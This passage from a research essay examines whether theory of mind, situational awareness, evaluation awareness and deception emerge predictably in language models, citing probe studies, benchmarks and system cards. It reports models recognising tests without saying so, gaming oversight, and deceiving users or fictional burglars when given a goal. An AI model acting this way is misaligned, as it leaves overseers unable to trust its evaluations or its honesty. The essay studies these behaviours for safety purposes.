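Post-training also changes the results. Both Rivière and colleagues and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it helped OLMo 2 13B with false belief passages that don't use "thinks". But Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that, across several model families, models trained for reasoning did worse on these passages, though better overall.

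### Keeping track of the scene

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether models learn to follow the events of a story before they can track beliefs about them. They gave the passages new endings that can be completed from the facts alone, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was".

OLMo 2 13B learned to say where an object was at the start and end of a story before it improved on the false belief task, and it became more accurate at locating the object than at the false belief task. It also learned to name the character who moved the object. This order could arise because the false belief task depends on the skills learned earlier, or because those skills appear more often in training text.

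More strangely, the model couldn't reliably name the character who first placed the object. It kept choosing the character who moved it later, even when the researchers reworded the question. In the wine story, this would mean answering Marta when the right answer is David.

It also made mistakes about Marta's beliefs. She moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she knows where it is. Yet when passages ended with a phrase like "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model leaned towards "garage". It did so more strongly when David had missed the move, as if it had attributed his false belief to her. The only other model to make this kind of mistake was a Pythia model with just 14 million parameters.

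The mistake about who first stored the wine may not be serious, because a reader mainly needs to know that David was away when Marta moved it. The mistakes about Marta are more serious, because a model that worked out beliefs from what each character had seen should find her case easier than David's. The results look more like the product of several partly connected skills than of a single ability to track beliefs, and Rivière and colleagues lean towards the same interpretation.

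### What a wrong answer shows

Some critics argue that even good scores on these tests don't show theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann describe a well-known example by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original version and failed the new one, which suggests it had learned how such stories usually go.

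But a wrong answer can have other causes. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors on Ullman's stories to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not infer that a person can see what is inside. When Pi and colleagues spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. In those cases, the model could apparently represent the belief but had failed at an earlier step.

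This reply defends theory of mind by making it clearer that the test requires several abilities: knowing about transparency, inferring what the person sees, and then inferring what she believes. A forecaster who dated theory of mind by when models first passed Ullman's stories might instead be dating when they learned that people can see through clear plastic bags.

### How newer models do

The open models in these studies are small by current standards, and newer models almost never get the basic question wrong. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-chat, what a character believed was in a container after someone had secretly changed its contents. The models answered correctly 99.7% of the time without writing out any reasoning first.

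Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether models could use such beliefs to make decisions. In his game, a model and its teammate play against two opponents. Characters put objects into containers, move them, and come and go. The model then learns, for example, that its teammate will have to name what is in a bag. It can tell the teammate something, with a half-point penalty, or pass without one. The model should speak up if the teammate left before someone swapped the apple in the bag for a ball, and pass if the teammate already has the right answer.

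Claude Opus 4.6 answered every direct question about the teammate's false belief correctly. But when it had to choose an action without writing out its reasoning, it scored only 60% on the task that mixed true and false beliefs. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. It tended to tell teammates things they already knew. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, its score rose to 100%. So the model could identify the belief and choose the right action from a stated belief, but it often failed to do both together. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98% with the ordinary stories.

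This is one of the clearest examples of a model having the parts of an ability before it can combine them. The problem mostly went away when models wrote out their reasoning, and the best models were then nearly perfect on every task. Developers who want to know what a model can do in practice would therefore have to test it with reasoning turned on.

Ackerman's results also provide evidence that the successful models were tracking beliefs. Their scores without written reasoning hardly changed when he added more events to the stories, but fell when he added more changes in what the characters knew or believed. A model that relied only on familiar story patterns would be less likely to show this difference.

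Models' scores on the tasks about other players also tended to rise and fall together. A single ability could explain this, but so could general capability. In another task, the model itself had left the room and had to account for the possibility that its own information was out of date. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance on this task, and scores on it didn't correlate with scores on any other. The ten people who played the game did about equally well on all the tasks.

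### Broader tests

Two larger benchmarks from 2026 cover much more than false beliefs. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task adapted from psychology. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80% right overall. Most models did very well on tasks about emotions, desires and non-literal language, but the median score was only about 20% on tasks about what someone else can perceive, even though the human annotators agreed on the answers.

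The results also don't follow the order in which children develop these abilities. Children usually learn that a person who looks at something then knows about it well before they learn that people can hide their feelings. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a task about the first and 96% on a task about the second.

Frequency is a plausible explanation. Novels often describe people hiding their feelings, but writers rarely explain that a woman who looked in a box knows what was in it. If it is correct, a model's training text matters more here than the order in which the abilities build on each other in children. But Tong and colleagues tested finished models, so their results show which tasks are hard, not which ones the models learned first. Describing a visual task in words may also make it harder.

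*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions about a story correctly also keep track of each character's beliefs. Models read a story and listed what each character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Some models answered all the usual questions about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while he was away.

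The two kinds of test ranked models differently. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine at listing beliefs and last at answering questions. Across models, one of the weakest skills was judging whether information was private, shared by some characters or known to everyone, with accuracy between 56% and 75%. The labels used to measure that accuracy came from another language model, and the researchers had checked them against human annotations for only 21 stories. The scores for listing beliefs also rose by 14 to 19 points when the researchers used a different model as the judge, so the rankings are more informative than the scores.

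Developers have since released stronger models than those tested in either benchmark, and some of the gaps may have closed. The unevenness still matters for forecasting, because a forecast of when GPT-5.1 would acquire theory of mind would have depended on whether the test was about hidden feelings or about what someone could see.

### Shared machinery inside models

The best case for treating at least part of theory of mind as one skill comes from research on how models track beliefs internally. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. For example, Ana fills a jug with milk while Ben fills a cup with tea.

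Prakash and colleagues found that the model they studied gives the characters, objects and states in a story internal labels, somewhat like reference numbers. To answer what Ana believes is in the jug, the model uses the labels for Ana and the jug to find the label of the matching state, then uses that label to retrieve the word "milk". If Ben can see Ana in the story, a further step retrieves information about what she did and updates Ben's beliefs. They call each of these steps a lookback, because the model goes back to earlier information when it needs it.

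*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on this account. It argues that a model uses the same internal slot for its answer whether the question is about a character's belief or about reality, and that a separate routing step determines which one it reports. This would help explain why one word can have such a large effect. A model could have both answers available and still select the wrong one because of how the question ends.

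These findings suggest that a model can reuse one procedure for many stories about beliefs. That supports the frequency view, because all of those uses would count towards the procedure's use frequency. But the procedure has several parts, and most of them aren't specific to minds. Models also need to link people, objects and places to follow a recipe or a football report.

A simpler belief skill may also appear much earlier than success on the false belief task. *Mechanist* (2026) traces how "belief heads" form during the pretraining of Pythia-1B. These small components help the model distinguish facts from beliefs that a prompt explicitly attributes to someone, such as Tom's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Yet Pythia-1B performs at chance on the false belief task, which requires it to infer what someone believes from what they saw. The model can apparently learn to separate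 stated beliefs from facts without learning to make that inference.

A forecaster then has to decide which part delays the ability. Linking objects to places is useful in so much text that a model has probably learned it long before it can pass the false belief task. Updating a character's beliefs according to what he could see is useful much less often, so its frequency is more likely to be the one that matters. Even a good estimate of that frequency would only help predict when a model will learn one kind of belief tracking, not when it will recognise a hidden feeling or detect that its own information is out of date.

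## Whether situational awareness is one ability

Situational awareness combines knowing facts about oneself, recognising the present setting, and acting on both. A model could have some of these without the others. *Taken out of context* gives an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medication every day. He doesn't look for the medication, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. Philosophers call what he lacks self-locating knowledge. A model could likewise know as much about safety tests as an engineer does without ever applying any of it to itself.

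### Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. The tasks include recognising text the model wrote, predicting its own behaviour, telling tests from real use, and following instructions that require self-knowledge.

TakeOverBench's web page *Situational Awareness* lists scores on a shorter version. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 39%, GPT-4 61%, o1-preview 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 85%. Newer models generally do better, but DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, scored 56%, less than the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

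A total score like this is useful for tracking progress but doesn't show whether the parts improve together. A model could gain 10 points by learning more facts about language models while getting no better at recognizing when it is being tested.

### Text written before the model existed

The frequency view has particular trouble explaining a model's knowledge of itself. The story about David and the wine contains everything a reader needs to work out what David believes, but pretraining text can't describe a model's users or test results, because people wrote it before the model had any. A model's knowledge of itself has to come from text about earlier systems, from inference, or from post-training.

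Text about earlier systems can teach a model the wrong facts about itself. On the web, "I am a language model trained by" probably continues with "OpenAI" more often than with any other name. As a model gets better at predicting web pages, it should therefore give "OpenAI" a high probability, which makes its self-description less accurate if another company is training it.

In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 finished models claimed that a different organisation had developed them. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) also found that models with a mistaken identity mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes related errors, such as claiming another model's abilities or sending users to another company's documentation. Pretraining may not be the only cause, because *Just Ask*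 suggests that text from the best-known developers also dominates the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts.

If a model never benefits during pretraining from knowing that it is a model, the use frequency of that knowledge is zero and the onset formula gives no onset.

*Taken out of context* looks for cases where situational awareness would help a model predict its training text. Suppose the developers deleted any document whose first 2,000 tokens matched those of an earlier one, and the training text included a paper explaining this rule. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model could predict this if it had been trained on that paper and recognised that the rule applied to its own training text. Self-knowledge might also help a model predict text that other language models wrote, because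 it could base its prediction on how it would continue the text itself.

The first kind of case must be extremely rare. The researchers add that a model might learn the same pattern from examples before it made the deduction. They also suggest a route that doesn't depend on better prediction. A model's training text comes mostly from American websites of the 2020s, which is a strange sample of everything people have written, but makes sense if somebody collected it to train a language model. A model with a detailed enough picture of the world might therefore come to include itself in that picture. The researchers call this discussion speculative, but if they are right, a model could acquire self-knowledge that nobody could have predicted by estimating how often it is used.

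Post-training is a more direct source, because developers reward accurate statements about the model, but it doesn't always help much. On the short version of SAD, Llama 2 went from 47% in the base version to 39% in the chat version with 7 billion parameters, from 42% to 49% with 13 billion, and from 50% to 51% with 70 billion.

### Using facts stated only in training

To use what it has read about safety tests, a model must recall it without a reminder in the prompt. *Taken out of context* calls this out-of-context reasoning and tests a simple form of it. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The models saw no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then asked in English how Pangolin would respond to a question, and the models had to answer in German without writing out any reasoning first.

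After being trained on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a GPT-3 that wasn't trained on any. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. When trained on 300 differently worded versions of each description, GPT-3 succeeded 17% of the time.

The model read each fact equally often in both cases, so the number of mentions can't explain the improvement. A defender of the frequency view could reply that understanding the fact was useful more often when the wording varied, because a model can predict the 300th identical copy by rote but predicts new wordings better if it has learned what the sentence means. This is a fair reply, but it implies that we can't forecast when a model will be able to use a fact just from how often the fact appears.

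Word order matters too. A model that had learned "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce his name when the researchers gave it a sentence that began with the mayor of Icardsville.

Recalling the facts was easier than acting on them. With enough data, even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but they improved much less at behaving like it. Larger models did better at both. Combining facts from two documents was harder still. For example, one document said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the question mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model succeeded 9% of the time. A model in a safety test might face a similar problem if it had read about its developer in one document and about the developer's tests in another.

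The researchers also showed that such facts can affect what a model learns later. They used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to review films as Pangolin would, in response to English prompts. A reply earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 points for being in German. Models previously trained on documents about Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time. Models previously trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin never found the larger reward.

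These models are old, and the researchers taught them the facts in a small artificial dataset, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Later work found that models can also infer facts about themselves that no document states. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could report that it writes insecure code, although the training text contained no statements about the model that would explain this.

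### Three studies of evaluation awareness

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness at many model sizes, so there is some evidence on whether it emerges predictably. They either ask a model whether a prompt or conversation comes from a test or from real use, or use a tool called a probe to look for that distinction in the model's internal activity.

To build a simple probe, researchers record the activity in one layer of the model for about 200 pairs of test-like and ordinary prompts, and subtract one average from the other:

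$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_{\text{real}}.$$

The result, $v$, is a direction in the model's activity. For a new prompt $x$ with average activity $\bar{a}(x)$, the probe's score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\bar{a}(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If the model represents the difference between tests and real use, test prompts should score differently from real ones.

Results for both methods are usually given as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

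Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, built a probe for every layer of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each probe on 400 SAD prompts and kept the best result for each model. They report that evaluation awareness increases with model size along a power law, and that this lets researchers forecast the behaviour of larger models.

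*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same kind of probe and the same SAD prompts, but tested more sizes within some families. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 with 2 billion parameters to 0.660 with 9 billion and 0.586 with 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 to 0.792 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered at larger sizes. With 400 prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by about 0.05, so the smaller changes may be noise, but Gemma 2's fall of 0.17 is too large to explain that way.

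*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested how well 37 models could classify 500 conversations. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Models with up to 2 billion parameters were close to chance, and a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUROC. Instruction tuning, which is part of post-training, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

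### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. The Qwen models didn't follow the trend, and Chaudhary and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because of unusual results, which they thought might come from earlier exposure to test data. Manek checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the SAD prompts and found no sign of it. Chaudhary and colleagues also included only one or two sizes of each model family except Gemma 3, so a rise and fall within a family would have been hard to see.

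Nayan and colleagues also used probes on SAD prompts, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives the best AUROC for each model, from the smallest to the largest in its family. Nayan and colleagues' figures are for instruction-tuned models or, for Qwen3, models answering without reasoning.

| Family and sizes in billions of parameters | Manek | Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1, 3) | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.70 |
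| Gemma 2 (2, 9, 27) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.69, 0.71, – |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | – | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | – |
| Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14) | – | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73, 0.68 |

Gemma 3, the family that Chaudhary and colleagues sampled most densely, improves steadily with size. Qwen3 rises and falls a little, as Qwen 2.5 does. A researcher could find a regular trend or no trend depending on which families they chose. But the choice of family can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because they disagree about whether Gemma 2 gets better or worse between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

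The scores also depend on how the probing was done. Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the distance between the AUROC and 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.3 counted as much as one that scored 0.7. Using only the best layer can also inflate a model's score. The Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters reached 0.81 in its best layer but averaged 0.51 over all its layers. Larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score, but this can't be the main cause, since a Llama model with few layers has the highest score in the table. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that one model scored much higher when the markers separating the user's message from the model's reply were in its standard format than when they were in either of two alternatives.

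What a probe finds inside a model can be very different from what the model answers. In Manek's study, the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had the highest probe scores in their family but did no better than guessing when asked directly. The smallest Gemma 2 model answered 77% of the direct questions correctly, and the largest 51%. The slope of 0.07 that Nayan and colleagues found comes from models' answers, so it doesn't directly contradict either of the other two studies.

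### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Test questions look different from ordinary requests. Many have four lettered options, for example, and few people write to a chatbot that way. A model could tell the two apart by their layout without recognizing that someone is evaluating it.

Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* She had another model rewrite real users' requests in the format of a benchmark. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to layout rather than style.

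She then trained a new probe on examples in which format and purpose varied separately. This probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test prompts. The model's activity therefore contains some information beyond format, but it is less clear that this information concerns being tested. All the conversational test prompts came from a single dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

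Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to check whether models' own answers depend on format, and for many models they did. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary conversations but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 and 0.491. The best score on these prompts, 0.622, came from a Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters.

Larger models may rely less on format to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details, such as made-up names. At around 12 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the prompt's purpose or recognising a known benchmark. Models' explanations don't always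 match how they reached an answer, but a second method gave a similar result. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal that a prompt was a test, compared with about 45% in the larger one.

If this holds up, evaluation awareness has at least two components that emerge at different points. The frequency view can easily explain the first, recognising the layout of a test, because exam questions and benchmarks are common on the web and this skill helps a model predict what comes next, such as a letter after "Answer:". The second, working out that someone is testing the model itself, has no such obvious use in pretraining.

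### Do the measures agree?

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. Models that were better at identifying tests were less likely to change how they handled harmful requests when the framing changed (−0.79). Skill at identifying tests in conversations did not correlate significantly with the probe scores (−0.11) or with scores on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18).

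Noise may explain some of the weak correlations, as with the adult tests of theory of mind, because many of the models scored close to chance on several measures. But a forecaster still can't assume that a trend in one measure will show up in another, so a general forecast of "evaluation awareness" based on a single curve is unreliable.

### What pretraining and post-training contribute

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested Olmo 3 models at several stages of training. In the base models, probes could already separate test prompts from real conversations. Their performance clearly improved after post-training on example answers and changed little in the later stages. The direction that separated the two kinds of prompt also shifted during training on example answers, then stayed almost the same.

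This fits Nayan and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning matters more than size. A base model can tell a school maths problem from a chat message because they are different kinds of text, and that may be most of what the probe detects before post-training. Once post-training has turned the model into an assistant, it can itself be the one being tested, and recognising that is closer to what evaluation awareness is supposed to mean. The experiment doesn't show that this change is why the probes improved, but if it is, a forecast from pretraining text would miss the most important step.

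### Acting on the difference

Models behave differently when the prompt describes the setting differently. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. A model that behaved well only for testers should have complied less when told about a grader and more when told the situation was real. These models seem to have become more cautious whenever the prompt raised the stakes, which they could do without understanding their own position.

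Developers report more worrying signs in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for when a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The company also warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish.

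In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and didn't always put it into words. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized evaluation awareness significantly more than earlier models did. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the company underestimates evaluation awareness in that model, and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out.

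Heidari and colleagues' experiments support this concern, though in smaller models. They scored how clearly each response showed awareness of being in a test, and at least 93.9% of every model's responses showed none. The probe scores barely predicted which responses would show it, with correlations below 0.19, but the models mentioned tests so rarely that the correlations could not have been very high. The probes did distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models, so a response that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed it.

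Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. If a model had the same awareness but kept it out of its written reasoning, testers who looked only at what it wrote would not have that warning, and could conclude that situational awareness emerged much later than it did.

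## What strategic misrepresentation adds to its component abilities

A model could be excellent at tracking beliefs, know exactly what it is, and still be a poor liar. The earlier list of components for the gearbox lie left out the seller's desire for the buyer to believe something false and his ability to withhold the truth, both of which a human seller takes for granted. The table adds these and shows what belief tracking and self-knowledge could contribute to each part of a deliberate, successful lie.

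| What the lie requires | From theory of mind | From situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that the false belief serves | Nothing | Nothing |
| A model of what the listener believes | Most of it | Facts about testers, if they are the listeners |
| A falsehood the listener will accept | A check against what the listener knows | A check against what testers know about the model |
| Withholding the true answer | Nothing | Nothing |
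| Consistency afterwards | A record of what the listener now believes | Nothing |

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives a longer list of nine capabilities, including long-term planning, persuasion and tool use. Many lies don't require all nine (the car seller doesn't need tools, for example), so a forecast based on the whole list could predict that deception will appear later than it does.

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Shi and colleagues distinguish making something up, leaving something out, and saying something true that misleads, as the seller does when he mentions that the car passed its inspection in March. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on misleading with the truth. This last kind probably requires the best understanding of the listener, so existing benchmarks rarely cover the deception that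 should depend most on theory of mind.

### Children who lie before they understand false beliefs

Research on children suggests that some lies need less theory of mind than one might expect. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese preschoolers three times over about eight months. In one game, a child hid a sticker under one of two cups and an experimenter asked where it was. She always looked under the cup the child indicated, and the child kept the sticker if she didn't find it.

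At the first test, when the children were just under four on average, they misled her on 4.6 of 10 turns. A child choosing cups at random would mislead her about as often, but the scores were so spread out that most children must have misled her either nearly every time or hardly ever. Only 10% of the children passed a false belief task at that age, so many of the children who regularly misled her must have failed it. By the last test, the children misled her on 8.4 of 10 turns, and 51% passed the false belief task.

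Understanding that other people can want different things predicted which children would go on to lie more, but understanding false beliefs did not. Knowing that others may lack information and being able to suppress an automatic response had weaker links with later lying, which just missed statistical significance. The result about desires is fragile because 91% of the children passed that test at the start, so it depends on the roughly nine who failed.

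A child can win this game without thinking about what the experimenter believes, just by learning that pointing to the wrong cup earns a sticker. A model might similarly fool the car buyer with stock phrases. But theory of mind seems to help. The researchers also cite an experiment in which three-year-olds who couldn't yet lie started lying after training in concepts such as wanting and knowing.

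Psychologists expect lying to require self-control because telling the truth is the automatic response. But according to *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, a meta-analysis of 47 papers found a real but small correlation (0.13) between children's lying and their executive functions, which include self-control and working memory. Keeping a lie going may require a further ability, since in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, children who understood planning better were better at keeping their later answers consistent with a denial.

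Consistency could be easier for a language model than for a child, since the model's earlier statements are still in the text it is continuing. Models still differ in whether they keep up a deception. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) instructed several models to deceive a user and then continued the conversation. GPT-4o and o1 mostly kept up the deception, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 largely stopped after their first answer. The result doesn't show whether those two were unable to continue or post-training made them return to honest answers.

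### Hagendorff's burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) describes the best-known test of whether models can deceive. In July 2023, Hagendorff gave ten models a story in which a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item. In the story, the model knows the answer and wants to prevent the theft, and it has to choose which room to point out. In a second story, the model chooses which of two boxes to label as containing the expensive item.

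Hagendorff paired each deception task with a false belief task about the same rooms or boxes, in which the model only had to predict where someone would look. He also wrote harder versions in which a third person has warned the listener to expect a trick. The resulting eight tasks each had 120 variants, with the answer options in both orders, for a total of 1,920 items.

GPT-2 XL gave the deceptive answer about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and a late version of GPT-3 did so 63% of the time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did far better on the simple tasks. The table shows the share of correct or deceptive answers, first for the rooms and then for the boxes.

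| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where an unsuspecting person will look | 99%, 83% | 99%, 98% |
| Deceive an unsuspecting burglar | 90%, 98% | 98%, 100% |
| Predict where a person who expects a trick will look | 86%, 94% | 95%, 99% |
| Deceive a burglar who expects a trick | 6%, 3% | 12%, 62% |

The last task requires a double bluff. A burglar who expects a trick will go to the room that the model doesn't point out, so the model has to tell him the truth to mislead him. GPT-4 could predict the burglar's choice 95% of the time but acted on that prediction only 12% of the time. Scores this far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models kept choosing the answer that would have fooled an unsuspecting burglar.

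When Hagendorff asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its score on the double-bluff task with the rooms rose from 12% to 70%, though ChatGPT didn't improve. The models often lost track of which item was in which place. Like Claude Opus 4.6 in Ackerman's game, GPT-4 had the belief but often failed to use it when choosing an action. Theory of mind scores alone would have suggested that GPT-4 could handle the double bluff.

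These results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a simple form of the capability existed by 2023. They don't show when it first appeared, because the ten models differed in size, training text and post-training, and Hagendorff didn't test checkpoints. He suggests that models learned to deceive from descriptions of deception in their training text. This is close to the frequency view, but he didn't measure how common such descriptions were.

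### Whether theory of mind predicts deception

Hagendorff also made the most direct comparison between the two abilities. Across his ten models, scores on the simple false belief tasks correlated with scores on the matching deception tasks at 0.61 for the rooms and 0.67 for the boxes. He warns against relying on such a small sample. A correlation across ten models has to reach roughly 0.65 to be statistically significant, so only the result for the boxes is. The tasks also shared most of their wording, and a model that couldn't follow the story would have failed both.

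There seems to be no larger test of whether theory of mind scores predict deception scores across models. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, argue that safety evaluations should measure theory of mind because of its role in deception. They found that it had improved less than reading comprehension across a series of open models, which doesn't test whether theory of mind predicts deception.

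*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) comes closer. It measured how much more often models broke their word in a game where doing so benefited them than in games where it didn't. This increase correlated at about 0.53 to 0.55 with scores on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles. But those puzzles test reasoning, so general ability could explain the result. A convincing study would need dozens of models and would have to show that theory of mind predicts deception even among models with similar general ability.

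Experiments on persuasion give reason to doubt that the link is close. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The listener lacks four facts. They would choose the persuader's favourite if they learned two particular facts, but a different proposal if they learned all four. The rules forbid false statements, so the persuader has to succeed by leaving facts out.

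In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the same group tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The first listener was a simple program that revealed its knowledge and preferences only when asked.

| Persuader and listener | Listener's knowledge and wishes shown | Persuader had to find them out |
|---|---|---|
| o3, program | 65% | 6% |
| People, program | 22% | 29% |
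| People, people | 35% | 34% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. But when people played the listener, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without being shown what they knew and wanted, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The lead over people is uncertain because the researchers kept only 87 games in these two groups, but o3's improvement from 6% to 51% is much larger.

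People may have volunteered useful information or responded to good rhetoric, either of which would let o3 influence them without the careful questioning that the program required. The researchers add that o3 might have failed with the program partly because of poor planning or memory, not only weak theory of mind. Newer models may also do better. Still, a forecaster who assumed that a model must be able to work out hidden beliefs before it can mislead people would have predicted the danger too late.

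### Who supplies the goal

Hagendorff's story gives the model the goal of stopping the burglar. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that such tasks can't show where a model's goals come from. Larger models may become better at deceiving because they have learned from more examples of people using deception to get what they want, but the goal in a particular test can still come entirely from the prompt. In Shkolnikov's words, "Emergent capability is not evidence of emergent provenance", where provenance means the source of the goal or strategy.

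Shkolnikov also argues that a false answer may have no goal behind it. If one coin toss decides whether a program trades on inside information and another decides whether it admits to the trade, the program will trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, but not because of the denial's effect on anyone. Researchers can test whether the advantage of lying matters by comparing two errors: denying a trade that happened and confessing to one that didn't. Only the denial protects a gain, so if a model is much more likely to make that error, the advantage is probably influencing its answer.

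This test can help judge claims that models deceive without being prompted to. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gave models logical problems with no stated reason to mislead, and treated a lopsided pattern of errors as a sign of deceptive intention. Its measures of deceptive intention and behaviour both rose as the problems got longer. But models also make more honest mistakes on longer problems, and it isn't clear what a model would gain from a wrong answer.

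Shkolnikov's argument changes the list of components without undermining Hagendorff's results as evidence of capability. The ability to pursue a stated goal may appear at a particular point in training, and the frequency view could apply to it because so much writing is about people pursuing goals. But a particular goal, such as stopping a burglar, doesn't have to be learned in pretraining, because a user can supply it in one sentence. A forecaster should treat the goal as available from the start.

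Hagendorff's experiments show how much the goal matters. When he removed the wish to stop a theft from the story, ChatGPT and GPT-4 misled the listener in only 17% of cases on average. When he then added a preface that encouraged them to think like ruthless competitors, GPT-4's rate rose from 0.4% to 60% in the task with rooms and from 23% to 91% in the task with boxes, though its abilities hadn't changed.

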